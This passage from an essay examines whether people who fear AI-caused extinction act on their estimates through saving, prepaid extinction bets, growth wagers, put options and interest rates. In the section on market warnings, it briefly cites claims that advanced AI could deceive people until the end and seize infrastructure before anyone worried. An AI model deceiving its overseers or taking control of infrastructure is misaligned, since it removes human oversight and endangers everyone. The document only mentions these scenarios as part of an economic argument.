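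Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, is often mentioned alongside Soares, but his reasons are different. In Marketplace's *How AI true believers are preparing for an economic revolution* (2023), he said he wasn't putting money into his 401(k) because he thought the chance of catastrophe over a longer period was substantial and he didn't want the money to be inaccessible. That is a reason to avoid locking savings away, and he may have been saving just as much in an ordinary account. It makes most sense for disasters with survivors, such as the AI-enabled war that Marketplace mentions, because neither accessible savings nor a pension would be of any use after human extinction.

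Hendrycks later said in *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier*, an Atlantic article (Wong, 2025), that he expected full automation by the time he could draw on his retirement savings, if people were still around. Futurism reported this as an expectation that humanity would be gone by then. The original remark leaves extinction open as a possibility but gives no probability for it, so we can't use it to check whether his saving matches a stated probability.

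Rob Price's *Get hot, do drugs, build a bunker*, in Business Insider, covers a larger group of cases. The Chinese blogger 不懂经 (2026) reprinted a full translation of it in *他们不交社保了，还准备把储蓄都花光*. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose estimate of about 80% is among the highest in circulation, told Price that he stopped saving for retirement in 2020, when he was 28. He has a good deal of money, much of it from company shares, and plans to have less each year. Under the benchmark, a wealthy person with such a high estimate should also spend savings down, so his plan is consistent with his estimate. He said he knew many other AI researchers who were doing the same, but he didn't name them.

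Price also met Aella, a sex researcher and sex worker with a large online following, who was gradually spending her savings and exercising less because of her fears about AI. She was also freezing many of her eggs, which would normally suggest that someone expects a future, but she said she was doing it for fun.

An AI researcher whom Price calls Henry gave about a 50% chance that AI would become powerful enough within a few years to threaten humanity's survival. He was building a shelter against engineered diseases and spending less than $10,000 on it, including three years of food. The shelter would be useless if AI killed everyone, so Henry must think he could survive some of the disasters he fears.

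Several people who have stopped saving don't mention catastrophe. Trenton Bricken, a researcher at Anthropic, stopped because he expected the world to be so different by the time he was 60 that he found it hard to imagine leaving his money in an account until then. The economist Anton Korinek and his wife Sharon told Marketplace that they weren't saving for their children's college and had booked a very expensive holiday. They expected AI to become smarter than most people, which would make college pointless even without a catastrophe. These choices are good evidence that all three expect AI to change the world, but almost no evidence about their p(doom).

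Bricken's colleagues may do the same. TBPN Digest's *Is the American dream obsolete?* (2026) says people at Anthropic "reportedly" skip 401(k) contributions because they think AI will make retirement savings irrelevant. It names no employees, doesn't say how many do this and cites no source, so the claim is little better than rumour. Even if it is true, TBPN Digest notes that the company's soaring value has made the decision easier. Employees with valuable shares already have money for retirement, so they may give up very little by skipping a 401(k).

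Other people respond to AI by saving more. David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University who is sceptical of grand predictions about AI, told Price that he had increased his savings because the future was uncertain. Haroon Choudery, who runs an AI start-up, saw the next few years as the last chance to build wealth for himself and his children before social positions become fixed. Someone who looked only at their saving might conclude that AI had affected them less than anyone else in the story.

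People on AI risk forums describe a similar range of responses. One regrets having paid anything into a pension, while another expects serious changes within two to five years and still saves for retirement. A third recalls an alignment researcher saying that nobody at his workplace paid more than the minimum into their pension. These accounts are informal and sometimes second-hand, and nobody has checked them against financial records.

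The cases reporters found show that some people with high estimates act on them with their own money, but not how common it is to stop saving. Reporters looked for people who had made unusual choices, so they were less likely to write about a researcher who gives extinction a 20% chance and pays into a pension every month.

### Surveys of AI worry and saving

Surveys can avoid this selection problem, but the available ones ask about losing a job rather than about dying. Researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston questioned a national panel of about 1,300 heads of household in December 2024 and December 2025. *How Concerns about Artificial Intelligence and Affordability Have Affected Workers’ Expectations* reports that the share of workers who expected to save a smaller share of their earnings in the coming year rose from 11% to 21%. After the researchers adjusted for income, age, recent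 saving and other differences, workers who feared losing their job to AI were about 8 percentage points more likely to expect to save a smaller share than workers who didn't.

Money trouble explains this at least as well as a belief that the future isn't worth saving for. In 2025, 35% of workers who could afford less than they could a year earlier expected to save a smaller share, compared with 11% of those who could afford the same. The survey also defined saving as income that a person neither spends nor invests, so a worker who moved money from a savings account into shares would count as saving less. Only about 10% of respondents in the 2025 wave feared losing their own job to AI, so any conclusions rest on a small group.

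*Threats of AI?*, a study in Luxembourg by Lee, Martin and Nguyen-Thi, found the opposite pattern. Workers who saw a greater risk from AI and other new technology contributed more to voluntary pension plans. The effect came mainly from people in less stable jobs. To test whether worry causes saving, the study used instrumental variables, a method that relies on differences in worry linked to factors that shouldn't otherwise affect saving. The Boston and Luxembourg results could both be right, because a threatened job gives people more reason to save but, once money gets tight, less ability to do it. The Luxembourg study also looked at what workers had actually done, whereas the Boston researchers asked about plans.

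The other survey evidence is much weaker. After Elon Musk said that AI would make retirement saving irrelevant, a Business Insider newsletter asked its readers whether they trusted AI enough to stop saving. According to Briefly's *Trust AI enough to bet your retirement?*, about 200 people responded, and 6% said they weren't worried about retirement and would let AI take care of the future. The respondents were self-selected, and the question was about abundance rather than catastrophe.

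No published survey appears to have asked the same people for their p(doom) and their saving rate. Such a survey would have to be large to detect a difference in saving between people with low estimates and people at the lower end of the high estimates. Under the logarithmic formula, people who see a 1% chance of catastrophe before retirement should save 19.8% of their income, and people who see a 10% chance should save 18.4%. If saving rates within each group typically differ from the group's average by about 15 percentage points (an assumed figure), researchers would need roughly 1,600 people in each group for a good chance of detecting the gap.

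Comparing people who put the chance of catastrophe at 1% with people who put it at 50% would take only about 50 respondents in each group, because the expected gap is almost 9 points. Researchers could add a few questions to a survey of AI experts like the one Grace and colleagues run. They would have to ask about the chance of catastrophe before the respondent retires, and about existing wealth, company shares and expectations of abundance or job loss. Otherwise, they could not distinguish a millionaire who saves little because they expect abundance from someone who saves little because they expect to die.

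## Public wagers on the end of the world

Outsiders can rarely check what somebody saves, but a few people with high estimates of the risk have made public bets on extinction, with the event, date and price in writing.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote in *Existential Risks* that "only a fool would bet on human extinction", since no winner could collect. A prepaid bet avoids this problem because the pessimist collects from the optimist at the start and pays out only if the disaster does not happen. The economist Garett Jones, on Econlib (2012), called this arrangement an "uninsurance policy".

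### When the pessimist gains

Suppose the pessimist receives X dollars now and owes kX, adjusted for inflation, after T years if the world survives. They put the chance of extinction before then at p. Let r be the real interest rate open to them, so that if they were sure to survive, they would value a dollar today as much as (1 + r)^T dollars in T years. They will have to repay with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost in today's money is (1 − p)kX/(1 + r)^T. They gain if that is less than the X they receive, which means

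p > 1 − (1 + r)^T / k.

The table applies this to three bets in which the pessimist repays double. The last three columns show how high the chance of extinction before the due date must be for the pessimist to gain.

| Bet | Terms | Time to run | r = 0 | r = 2% | r = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan and Eliezer Yudkowsky, 2017 | $100 for $200 | 13 years | 50% | 35% | 6% |
| Vasco Grilo and Greg Colbourn, 2024 | €10,000 for €20,000 | 3.7 years | 50% | 46% | 40% |
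| Caplan and Greg Colbourn, 2026 | $250 for $500 | 3.7 years | 50% | 46% | 40% |

The interest rate matters most in the 2017 bet because it runs for thirteen years. At 5.5% a year, $100 would double by 2030 anyway. Caplan (2017) called the deal "primarily a bet that annualized real interest rates stay below 5.5%".

The formula compares the bet with doing nothing, but a bank loan may be better than either. In a comment on Caplan's post, the economist Scott Sumner asked how the bet differed from any other loan, since nobody repays a mortgage after the world ends. Financially, the two are almost the same, so anyone who could borrow from a bank until 2030 at a real rate below 5.5% would have got better terms there than from the bet, however high their p(doom).

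### What the bettors revealed

Yudkowsky, one of the best-known people to predict that AI will kill everyone, said he accepted the bet because he wanted to use Caplan's winning streak and his own losing streak to keep the world going, and he had this purpose written into the terms. Caplan had never lost a public bet. In 2016, Yudkowsky had lost two bets of several thousand dollars, against AlphaGo beating Lee Sedol at Go and against Donald Trump becoming president. Yudkowsky said the bet with Caplan did "not necessarily represent a strong epistemic stance", but acknowledged that people might draw conclusions from his thinking that survival to 2030 was the most he could reasonably ask for.

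The terms also cover only part of what people mean by doom. If any biological humans are still living on Earth in 2030, Yudkowsky owes the $200, even if AI systems control everything. He would also owe it if AI caused human extinction five years later.

Caplan's side of the bet is just as uninformative about how likely he thinks extinction is. An optimist who has no use for money after extinction gains whenever the probability of extinction is below the threshold. Caplan calls the idea fanciful, but with interest at 2%, he should have taken the 2017 bet even if he gave extinction a 30% chance.

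In *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (21 April 2026), Caplan announced that Colbourn (spelled "Colburn" in the post) had agreed to the same doubled repayment, due on 1 January 2030. Caplan argued that AI had advanced faster since 2017 than most people expected, so pessimists should be even more confident that he would lose. But the shorter term also makes the deal much more expensive for them, raising the real interest rate from 5.5% to about 21% a year.

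Caplan also remarked that Yudkowsky had "legions of disciples" and that until Colbourn, none had tried to make the same bet with him. Most people with high estimates would be right to refuse. At 5% interest, the 2026 terms suit only someone who puts the chance of extinction before 2030 at 40% or more, which is equivalent to about 75% over ten years if the risk is the same every year. On the same assumption, someone who gives extinction a 50% chance over ten years gives it only about a 23% chance before 2030, and would expect to lose money by accepting.

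Small stakes weaken the evidence further. A bet is credible evidence of a belief only if it would be too expensive for someone who lacked the belief. At 5% interest, a person who saw no danger would have lost about $6 in today's money by taking Yudkowsky's side in 2017, and about $167 by taking Colbourn's in 2026. Some writers who saw no danger would accept losses that small in exchange for a mention on a popular economics blog.

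Colbourn's earlier bet was far more serious. In *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us all*, Grilo (2024) describes giving €10,000 to PauseAI, a campaign group that Colbourn supports. If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, they must send Grilo, or an organization he chooses, €20,000 adjusted for inflation. Someone in Colbourn's position who saw no danger would be giving up about €6,700 in today's money, on top of the €10,000 that went to PauseAI.

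Colbourn had said that artificial general intelligence was zero to five years away and about 90% likely to end in doom if it arrived. When discussing the bet, he put his chance of not having to repay at about 50%, which would make the bet roughly break-even at zero interest. But he expected his start-up and cryptocurrency investments to more than double by the due date if humanity survived, and he thought money for PauseAI in 2024 would do far more good than twice as much in 2028. Either belief could justify the bet even with a much lower estimate of extinction risk. He said his main aim was to reduce that risk, partly by getting others to take it seriously. The bet is therefore good evidence that he cares a great deal about AI risk, but much weaker evidence that he believed the 50% figure.

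Grilo guesses that the yearly risk of extinction over the next decade is one in ten million. His acceptance of the bet is almost no evidence that he believes this, because he would have expected to gain at any risk below about 40% if he trusted Colbourn to pay. His own calculation was mostly about whether Colbourn would pay. He estimated that shares would return 5% a year, so he needed to receive at least 60% of the promised money, and he expected to receive more.

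An older and much smaller bet would be better evidence of Yudkowsky's credence. A commenter called "entirelyuseless" wrote under Caplan's 2017 post that he had paid Yudkowsky $10 in 2008 in exchange for a promise of $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if someone created an unaligned superintelligence and it did not destroy the world. Ignoring interest, Yudkowsky would expect to profit only if he put the chance of that outcome below 1%. Someone who accepted those odds and thought superintelligence likely would have to be nearly certain that an unaligned one would be fatal. But the only account of the bet is a blog comment, and $10 is a very small sum.

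### Would sincere pessimists borrow heavily?

Caplan says he has never met an AI doomer who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy the final years, and that people who took the view seriously "obviously would". In theory, he has a point about some of them. Consider a worker who earns $60,000 a year for another 35 years, can borrow without interest and sees a 50% chance of extinction in exactly five years. Under logarithmic utility, they should spend $105,000 a year until then, borrow $225,000 to do it, and live on $52,500 a year afterwards if they survive. At a 10% chance, the best debt falls to about $28,000. (All these figures are assumed.)

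Real lenders charge interest, and this rules out borrowing for many people with high estimates. If someone would otherwise borrow at a real rate of up to r, a yearly extinction risk of h justifies paying up to i, where

(1 + i)(1 − h) = 1 + r.

If r = 5%, a 10% risk over ten years raises the acceptable rate only to about 6%. A 50% risk over ten years raises it to between 12% and 13%, so many ordinary loans would look attractive. Bloom's professor, who puts the risk at 99% over ten years, should accept a rate of about 66%, which would make even credit card debt seem cheap.

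They may not be able to borrow enough. A bank is unlikely to give the worker on $60,000 an unsecured loan of $225,000. Colbourn said he couldn't get bank loans because he had no stable income, even though he owned a rental house and other investments. He could borrow against cryptocurrency at about 10%, but the rate might rise and he could lose his collateral if prices fell.

Most personal loans also require monthly payments. On a five-year loan of $50,000 at 12%, the borrower pays about $1,112 a month. If the world ended after three years, the borrower would already have repaid about $40,000. A pessimist would do better with a loan that leaves most of the repayment until the end of the term. One of Jones's readers suggested a large mortgage of this kind on remote rural land and wondered why survivalists weren't deep in debt, adding that perhaps they were hedging their bets.

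Caplan also assumes that pessimists want to enjoy their final years. Someone who thinks money can help prevent a catastrophe has a reason to borrow and give it away. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish suggest that philanthropists might do this if markets are underestimating how soon advanced AI will arrive. Others may not be short of money. In *Is this a good way to bet on short timelines?* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo, posting as kokotajlod, offered to pay people who expected slower progress for either a two-hour conversation or a promise to admit publicly that he was right if they later came to agree with him. Not borrowing is weak evidence that people with aims like these are insincere. It is stronger evidence of insincerity in someone who gives extinction a very high chance within a few years, has good access to credit and mainly wants to enjoy life.

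### The money set aside for repayment

Betting can also leave pessimists who intend to repay with less to spend before the due date. Suppose Colbourn puts enough in a safe account to repay Caplan. At 2% real interest, he needs about $465 today to have $500 in 2030. Caplan gave him $250, so he has to add $215 of his own money, even if he is certain that everyone will die in 2029. Several people in the discussion of Grilo's bet raised this objection, and one argued that Colbourn would do better to donate the €10,000 himself.

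Colbourn replied that he planned to keep about half his money for the long term anyway, because he saw about a 50% chance of surviving the next five years. He could repay Grilo out of that half. This answers the claim that the bet forces him to lock up extra money, but he could also have donated €10,000 from the same savings without promising to pay back twice as much. By betting, he gained publicity. He said he wanted to back his views with money, preferably against someone who dismissed AI risk.

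A prepaid bet lets a pessimist spend more now if they will repay out of future wages, or out of property they can't easily sell or borrow against. But the optimist then has to worry about default, particularly because a person who expects extinction has less reason to prepare to repay. Jones thought the real barrier was the pessimist's "own trustworthiness". He suggested that the pessimist repay $2 after twelve years for each $1 received today if there is collateral, and perhaps $4 if there isn't.

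Colbourn offered to bet up to $250,000 and to sell his rental house if he lost. He considered using the house as security, but had heard that a court probably wouldn't enforce the contract. Repayment is hard to guarantee, which is one reason to expect few large prepaid bets even if many people on both sides are sincere.

### Bets on growth, jobs and policy

Bettors can avoid the problem of collecting after extinction by choosing an event both sides would survive, but then they are no longer betting on catastrophe.

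*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms of the largest such wager, made in August 2026. The philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho. MacAskill's side wins if US output per person, after inflation, rises at least 15% above its previous peak within a year, at any time before the end of 2033. His side breaks even at a 20% chance of winning if money is worth the same to them either way, or at 33% if a boom would halve the value of an extra dollar. MacAskill's winnings would go to a charity working on AI safety or other existential risks, so he may care less about how rich everyone else has become.

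The bet measures belief in explosive growth, which someone with a p(doom) of zero could share. MacAskill's side could even win because of a catastrophe. Only humans count towards the population under the bet's terms, so if AI killed a sixth of Americans while machines kept output steady, output per person would rise by 20% and his side would win. The stakes show that people who disagree about AI will risk substantial sums, even without escrow, when both sides can expect to be paid if they win.

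Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, made a bet with Caplan that he could win after either a boom or a disaster. According to Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Karnofsky wins $5,000 if world output in any year up to 2044 is at least four times its 2024 level or at most half of it. Otherwise Caplan wins $1,000. Karnofsky breaks even if the combined chance of the two outcomes is about 17%, but the bet doesn't show how likely he thinks each one is. The terms don't require AI to be the cause, so a nuclear war that halved output would count. Karnofsky would win nothing if humanity went extinct, because the bet is void if either man dies before it resolves. The bet mainly measures whether he expects the world economy to change on an unprecedented scale.

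In February 2026, the writer Freddie deBoer proposed a bet on economic disruption to Scott Alexander. Kling's *AI and the Economy* quotes him as choosing economic terms because they are "more-or-less objective and measurable". DeBoer would win if, on 14 February 2029, the US economy met all 17 conditions listed in Manifold's *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander?* Those conditions would allow unemployment to reach 18%, output to fall by 30% and the S&P 500 share index to lose 60% of its value.

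Alexander preferred a ten-year term, and the two didn't settle on a bet, according to TBPN's *Writer Fredrik deBoer bets against AI economic apocalypse* (2026). DeBoer saw the longer term as a retreat from an extravagant claim to a safer one. But in *My AI Opinions* (2026), Alexander gives AI that could do 90% of knowledge work a 25% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2034. On those numbers, he should turn down a three-year bet at even odds. A ten-year bet might favour him if the economic effects followed quickly enough.

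Even if deBoer lost, the cause might have little to do with catastrophe. Traders on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, gave him about a 60% chance of meeting all 17 conditions, and only a 71% chance of meeting the condition that no occupational category would lose half its jobs. Commenters disagreed about whether "category" meant a broad group of occupations or a single one, such as interpreters and translators. On the narrow reading, deBoer could lose because machine translation got better. Grilo's $2,000 bet with the forecaster David Manheim that US unemployment in 2027 will be below 8% has a similar weakness, since an ordinary recession could decide it.

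Another proposal is for pessimists to bet that governments will adopt strong AI safety policies, such as a moratorium on new data centres, because they would then collect in the futures where they are most likely to be alive. Suppose someone gives a moratorium a 20% chance, and puts the risk of extinction at 10% with one and 60% without. If both sides pay later and only survivors settle, this person should pay up to 36 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the moratorium passes. That price depends on both their political forecast and how much they think the policy would help. An observer who saw only the price couldn't distinguish them from someone who was unworried about extinction and gave the moratorium a 36% chance. The bet also gives the other side a reason to oppose the moratorium.

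### Prediction markets on extinction

Yudkowsky hoped in 2007 that apocalypse bets could support a prediction market, in which people trade tickets on future events and the prices serve as forecasts. In his scheme, someone who expected the world to last until 2030 would make yearly payments to someone who expected it to end in 2020. If the world hadn't ended by then, the second person would make double payments to the first after 2020. John_Maxwell notes in *Less Wrong/2007 Articles/Summaries* that Yudkowsky later realized this wouldn't work.

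A simpler market might sell one ticket that pays $1 in three years if humanity is extinct and another that pays $1 if it survives. Nobody could collect on the extinction ticket, so traders would buy it only to resell it, and its price may reflect how frightened they expect other traders to become. People who are sure of extinction could try to sell survival tickets instead, but an exchange would normally make them deposit the full payout in advance, and they couldn't spend that money before the extinction they expect.

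The price of an extinction ticket can also be too high. If traders can earn 5% a year elsewhere and the exchange pays no interest, a survival ticket is worth only about 86 cents today, even to someone certain that humanity will survive. The extinction ticket could therefore sell for 14 cents even if every trader thought extinction impossible, because none of them would have a reason to correct the price. It could also sell for almost nothing even if many of them thought extinction likely.

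## Whether believers should hedge in financial markets

A bet on human extinction is useless to the winner, but share prices can fall well before any catastrophe, and some contracts pay out when they do. Tyler Cowen has argued since 2024 that people who fear AI should therefore buy protection against a market crash, and that their failure to do so shows what they really expect.

Cowen made the case for hedging in two Marginal Revolution posts, *A funny feature of the AI doomster argument* (October 2024) and, more fully, *Mistakes in financial economics* (August 2026). He thinks that in many, and perhaps almost all, of the bad scenarios, there would be visible trouble and share prices would fall before everyone died. Put options that pay only after a large fall are cheap, so a worried person could spend $5,000 or $10,000 a year on them, keep the rest of their savings in shares and cash in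 while there was still time. Few if any of them do. Cowen suggests that this is because "deep down" they sense that AI "really won't be that bad after all".

Suppose a share index stands at 7,300, and a one-year put option with a strike price of 5,100 costs 40. If the index has fallen about 41%, to 4,300, when the option expires, the put pays 800, or twenty times its price. If the index is at 5,100 or higher, the buyer loses the whole 40.

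### Would there be a warning?

A common reply is that nobody would have time to profit. At a conference in Berkeley in 2024, people told Cowen that advanced AI would be so good at deception that the end would come as a complete surprise. A Twitter user quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Adding to the barrel of finance fallacies* thinks that AIs would control all infrastructure before any human began to worry.

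Cowen answers that the person saying this is already worried. If the evidence is going to get stronger, it should persuade some investors too, and prices should start to fall. He asks why the worried person is so confident now if the evidence will never persuade anyone else.

This is a good answer to someone who expects years of mounting evidence. But investors can become more worried about AI without selling their shares, because much of the evidence that AI is dangerous is also evidence that it is powerful, and powerful AI should be profitable until something goes wrong. AI extinction became a widely discussed topic in September 2026, and the Nasdaq share index still reached a record in October, according to The Next Web.

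The value of a hedge also depends on when other investors recognize the danger. Prices usually fall before bad news arrives because people who sell early profit when everyone else catches on. If everyone else catches on a week before the end, the early seller has only a week to spend the profit. Rohit Krishnan, who writes the blog Strange Loop Canon, at first thought people who expect no warning were wrong to say they couldn't bet, but he changed his mind. He still thinks anyone who expects a slower catastrophe should at least buy long-dated puts and keep renewing them.

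Cowen adds that if the world ends suddenly, the buyer has lost nothing, since they would never have spent the savings that paid for the premiums. That is true but helps his case only slightly, because someone who puts the chance of sudden extinction this year at 2% has a 98% chance of avoiding it, and in most of those futures they are $5,000 poorer.

### Would share prices fall?

The journalist Tom Chivers disputes that believers should expect a crash. He thinks AI will most likely boost the economy enormously, with a "non-trivial tail risk" that it kills everyone. Betting against shares would be a terrible idea if the economy booms and pointless if everyone dies. Cowen replies that Chivers can own shares and also buy put options, so that a boom costs him only the premiums.

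A boom makes the puts harder to manage, though. If the index doubled from 7,300 to 14,600 and then halved, it would be back where it started, and a put with a strike price of 5,100 would pay nothing despite one of the worst crashes in history. For the hedge to pay out, the buyer would have to replace that put with one at a higher strike price after the boom and before the crash.

*The end times portfolio is long*, a 2024 post from the blog Model Thinking that Climateer Invest's *Do negative potential effects of AI imply shorting the market?* (2025) reprinted in part, gives a more general reason for believers to keep their shares. With one share fund and one safe bond, the standard formula for the fraction of savings to hold in shares is

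w = (μ − r) / (ησ²),

where μ is the expected return on shares, r is the return on the bond, σ is the volatility of shares and η is the saver's aversion to risk. The chance of extinction doesn't appear in the formula, because extinction would make shares and bonds equally worthless. It is a reason to save less, but not to move savings from shares to bonds. If the saver expects shares to beat bonds by 4 percentage points a year, with a volatility of 16%, and η is 3, they should keep 52% of their savings in shares whether their p(doom) is 1% or 50%.

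But this assumes that AI won't make shares a worse investment during the saver's lifetime, which Cowen disputes. Adding a 1.2% yearly chance that shares lose half their value reduces the figure from 52% to about 40%. So a believer who agrees with Cowen about the warning stage has a reason to own fewer shares, which they can do without paying premiums, but still has no reason to bet against the market overall.

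### What the insurance costs

Rob Wiblin, a podcast host, raised practical objections, including that worried people don't know which shares to bet against or when. Cowen replied that if they can't tell which companies would suffer, the risk can't be very systemic, and that they don't need options lasting ten years. A put on a whole index removes the need to pick companies. Timing is a bigger problem, because someone who doesn't know when the market will fall has to buy new puts every year to stay hedged.

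Suppose a worried person spends $5,000 a year on puts that pay $100,000 in a crash. They break even on average if the chance of a crash is 5% a year. A 30% chance of catastrophe over ten years is about 3.5% a year. If the buyer expects the market to crash before the catastrophe in a third of those cases, the chance of a payout from an AI crash is only a little over 1% a year. The table shows the expected yearly payout from such crashes for buyers with different estimates.

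| Stated probability over ten years | If a third of catastrophes follow a crash | If all of them do |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $350 | $1,050 |
| 30% | $1,200 | $3,500 |
| 50% | $2,200 | $6,700 |
| 99% | $12,300 | $36,900 |

At a 30% probability of catastrophe, puts bought purely as protection against AI would lose money on average even if every catastrophe came with a warning. At 50%, they would be worth buying only if at least three-quarters of catastrophes came with a warning. They are a bargain in both columns only at something like the 99% that Bloom heard from the professor.

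Puts also pay out in ordinary crashes, so the table understates their value. If ordinary crashes have a 3% chance each year, they add $3,000 to every figure. If a third of catastrophes follow a crash, the person at 30% then expects to get back about $4,200 of their $5,000, and the person at 50% expects a small profit.

The person with a p(doom) of 30% loses money on average by hedging, but the first few dollars of cover are still worth buying if a dollar would be worth about a fifth more to them in a crash. Under logarithmic utility, this means their spending would have to fall by more than about a sixth. Someone with a p(doom) of zero would need to expect a fall of about 40%. An engineer whose salary and savings both depend on an AI company could easily meet the lower threshold, so Cowen's advice is reasonable for some people with high estimates. The case for hedging is much weaker for a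 civil servant with a secure job and few shares.

The buyer also needs time to use the money. If extinction followed the crash within a few months, the buyer could enjoy spending some of $100,000, but most of it would be wasted unless it went to people trying to prevent the catastrophe. In his 2024 post, Cowen suggests sending the profits to Somalia to relieve suffering in the last few years before extinction.

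Many kinds of visible trouble wouldn't make these puts pay out. If the index fell by 20% a year for three years, it would lose almost half its value, but a buyer who renewed each year at a strike price 30% below the current level would collect nothing. The $100 billion in added cyber costs that Cowen mocks worriers for finding too mundane to count probably wouldn't cause the kind of crash that the puts insure against either, since it is less than 0.1% of the world's yearly output.

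### What worried people buy instead

In *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, Yglesias (2026) writes that the investment advice he has received from people worried about AI safety is mostly optimistic. They told him to buy shares in the chipmaker Nvidia, which paid off well, or to take a job at Anthropic for the shares. Some recommend buying large amounts of call options on share indexes, which pay out if prices rise a lot. He explains that these people expect AI to transform the economy and also see some chance that it will kill everyone. The first belief matters more for an investor, so their real disagreement is with investors who think AI is a bubble.

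Cowen doesn't count such investments as evidence, because someone who buys shares for the wrong reasons will still earn a normal return. That is true of an index fund but not of the call options, which expire worthless if the boom doesn't come and so are as costly a signal as his puts. But buying the calls only signals a belief in rapid progress. Krishnan makes the same point about Nvidia shares, whose buyers are betting that AI will be big and influential but not that it will be deadly.

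AI shares can also be a form of insurance. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) models a sudden leap in AI that raises total consumption by half but halves the share going to ordinary households, leaving them 25% worse off, while dividends from AI companies more than triple. Because AI shares pay most when households are poorest, even a 1% annual chance of such a leap makes investors in the model pay roughly twice as much for a dollar of AI dividends as for a dollar of other dividends. A chance of extinction weakens this reason to buy AI shares.

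Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, assumed these values rather than estimating them. AI agents wrote everything after the preface, and Chen acknowledges several errors, including a proposition about AI development that is wrong as written. But the argument for the hedge doesn't depend on that proposition. A programmer who fears losing her job to AI could sensibly own Nvidia shares as a hedge. If she also fears dying because of AI, there may be nothing useful she can buy to hedge against that.

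The claim that worried people don't bet against AI has at least one possible exception. Tunguz (2026), in *The AI Skepticism Map*, reports that Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, and the investor Michael Burry had both bet heavily against AI shares. Tunguz mentions these trades alongside questions about how fast AI chips lose their value, a worry about profits rather than survival.

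Nobody seems to have surveyed the investments of people with high estimates. Cowen's "few (if any)" is an impression, and Yglesias is describing people he knows. Even if Cowen is right that they rarely buy puts, most of them could have good reasons not to. They may expect a boom, expect no warning, or think the premiums are too high. Cowen has a stronger case against someone who thinks catastrophe is very likely within a few years, expects a market crash first and would lose a lot in it.

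### What interest rates reveal

Believers could also bet on interest rates. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that real interest rates (rates after inflation) should rise if investors come to expect either extinction or very rapid growth. Either expectation is a reason to save less, so borrowers have to offer more to get a loan. In the simplest version,

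r = ρ + σg,

where r is the real interest rate, ρ is the rate at which people discount the future, g is the growth they expect and σ is how strongly they prefer steady spending to a feast later on.

The risk of extinction is part of ρ. A 20% chance of extinction over 30 years is about 0.7% a year, so it should add about 0.7 percentage points to the 30-year real rate. Growth can have a much larger effect. If ρ is 1% and σ is 1, then investors who become certain that the economy will grow by 30% a year instead of 2% should push the real rate from 3% to 31%.

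In a forum post earlier in 2023, Chow and colleagues combined the two effects. In their model, the 30-year real rate was 2.8% if nobody expected transformative AI, and 5.9% if investors thought it had about a 45% chance of arriving by 2043. For the second figure, they assumed that such AI would have a 15% chance of killing everyone. Raising that chance from zero to 100% moved the rate only from 5.8% to 6.3%. So even if investors did push up rates because they expected transformative AI, an observer could learn almost nothing about their p(doom) from the increase.

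At the end of 2022, the 30-year real rate in the United States was 1.6%, and Chow and colleagues concluded that investors thought transformative AI was very unlikely within ten years. Rates have risen a lot since then. In August, 30-year inflation-linked government bonds (TIPS) sold at a real yield of 2.973%, the highest for that maturity in nearly 25 years (TipsWatch, *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%*, 2026). Ten-year TIPS yielded 2.95% above inflation in early December (Lange, *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation*, 2026).

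The 30-year rate has therefore risen by about 1.4 points, but this shouldn't be read as investors pricing in transformative AI, even though it is slightly more than the model gives for a 20% chance by 2043. TipsWatch attributes the 2026 rise mostly to an inflation shock, and Econbrowser's *Major Shocks, Major Real Interest Rate Increases* (2026) shows big jumps after President Trump's "Liberation Day" tariff announcement and the start of the US-Iran war. Other causes move rates so much that nobody could isolate the 0.7 points from a 20% risk of extinction.

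One way to isolate AI's effect on interest rates is to study how they move around AI news. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025, revised July 2026), Andrews and Farboodi examined US bond yields around 30 major model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. They fell mainly around releases that led users of the forecasting site Metaculus to expect general AI sooner. The simple theory instead predicts that yields rise when investors grow more confident of a boom or more afraid of extinction.

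In the simplest model that Andrews and Farboodi consider, investors may have lowered their growth forecasts, or they may have come to see extreme outcomes in which money has no value (extinction or unlimited abundance) as less likely. If extreme outcomes explained everything, the average release would have cut the yearly probability investors gave them by about 0.1 percentage points. Thirty lasting cuts of that size add up to about 3 percentage points a year. Investors would therefore have needed to start in 2022 with about a 60% probability of such outcomes within 30 years, which is hard to believe.

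Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) answered its title's question with a flat "No", based on an earlier version of Andrews and Farboodi's paper. In the revised version, they conclude that investors do seem to take the possibility seriously, because AI news moves the prices of assets with no direct connection to AI, but they don't settle which of investors' beliefs changed. The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, written with the economists Howard Kung and James Paron, questions whether investors became more pessimistic about growth. Andrews and Farboodi credit Kung and colleagues with the explanation that good news about AI improves the government's expected finances and so makes its bonds safer.

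Other objections apply to the theory itself. Greater uncertainty about the future could make people save more as a precaution, which would lower rates. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) quotes Nicholas Decker, who points out that AI might make future goods so much better that a dollar would be worth more later than now. People would then save more rather than less. A reader of a companion post by Chow and colleagues adds that fund managers are paid to pick investments that will do well, not to find out whether the risk of extinction is 1% or 10%.

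Bond prices reflect the views of investors at large, so they can't show whether Soares or Kokotajlo believes his own number. Neither has enough money to move them. Someone with a high estimate who thinks rates are too low can take that as a reason to doubt their forecast or as a chance to profit from other investors' mistake. Christiano has written that he bet against 30-year government bonds, which fits his 50% estimate but would also make sense for someone who expected an economic boom without a catastrophe.

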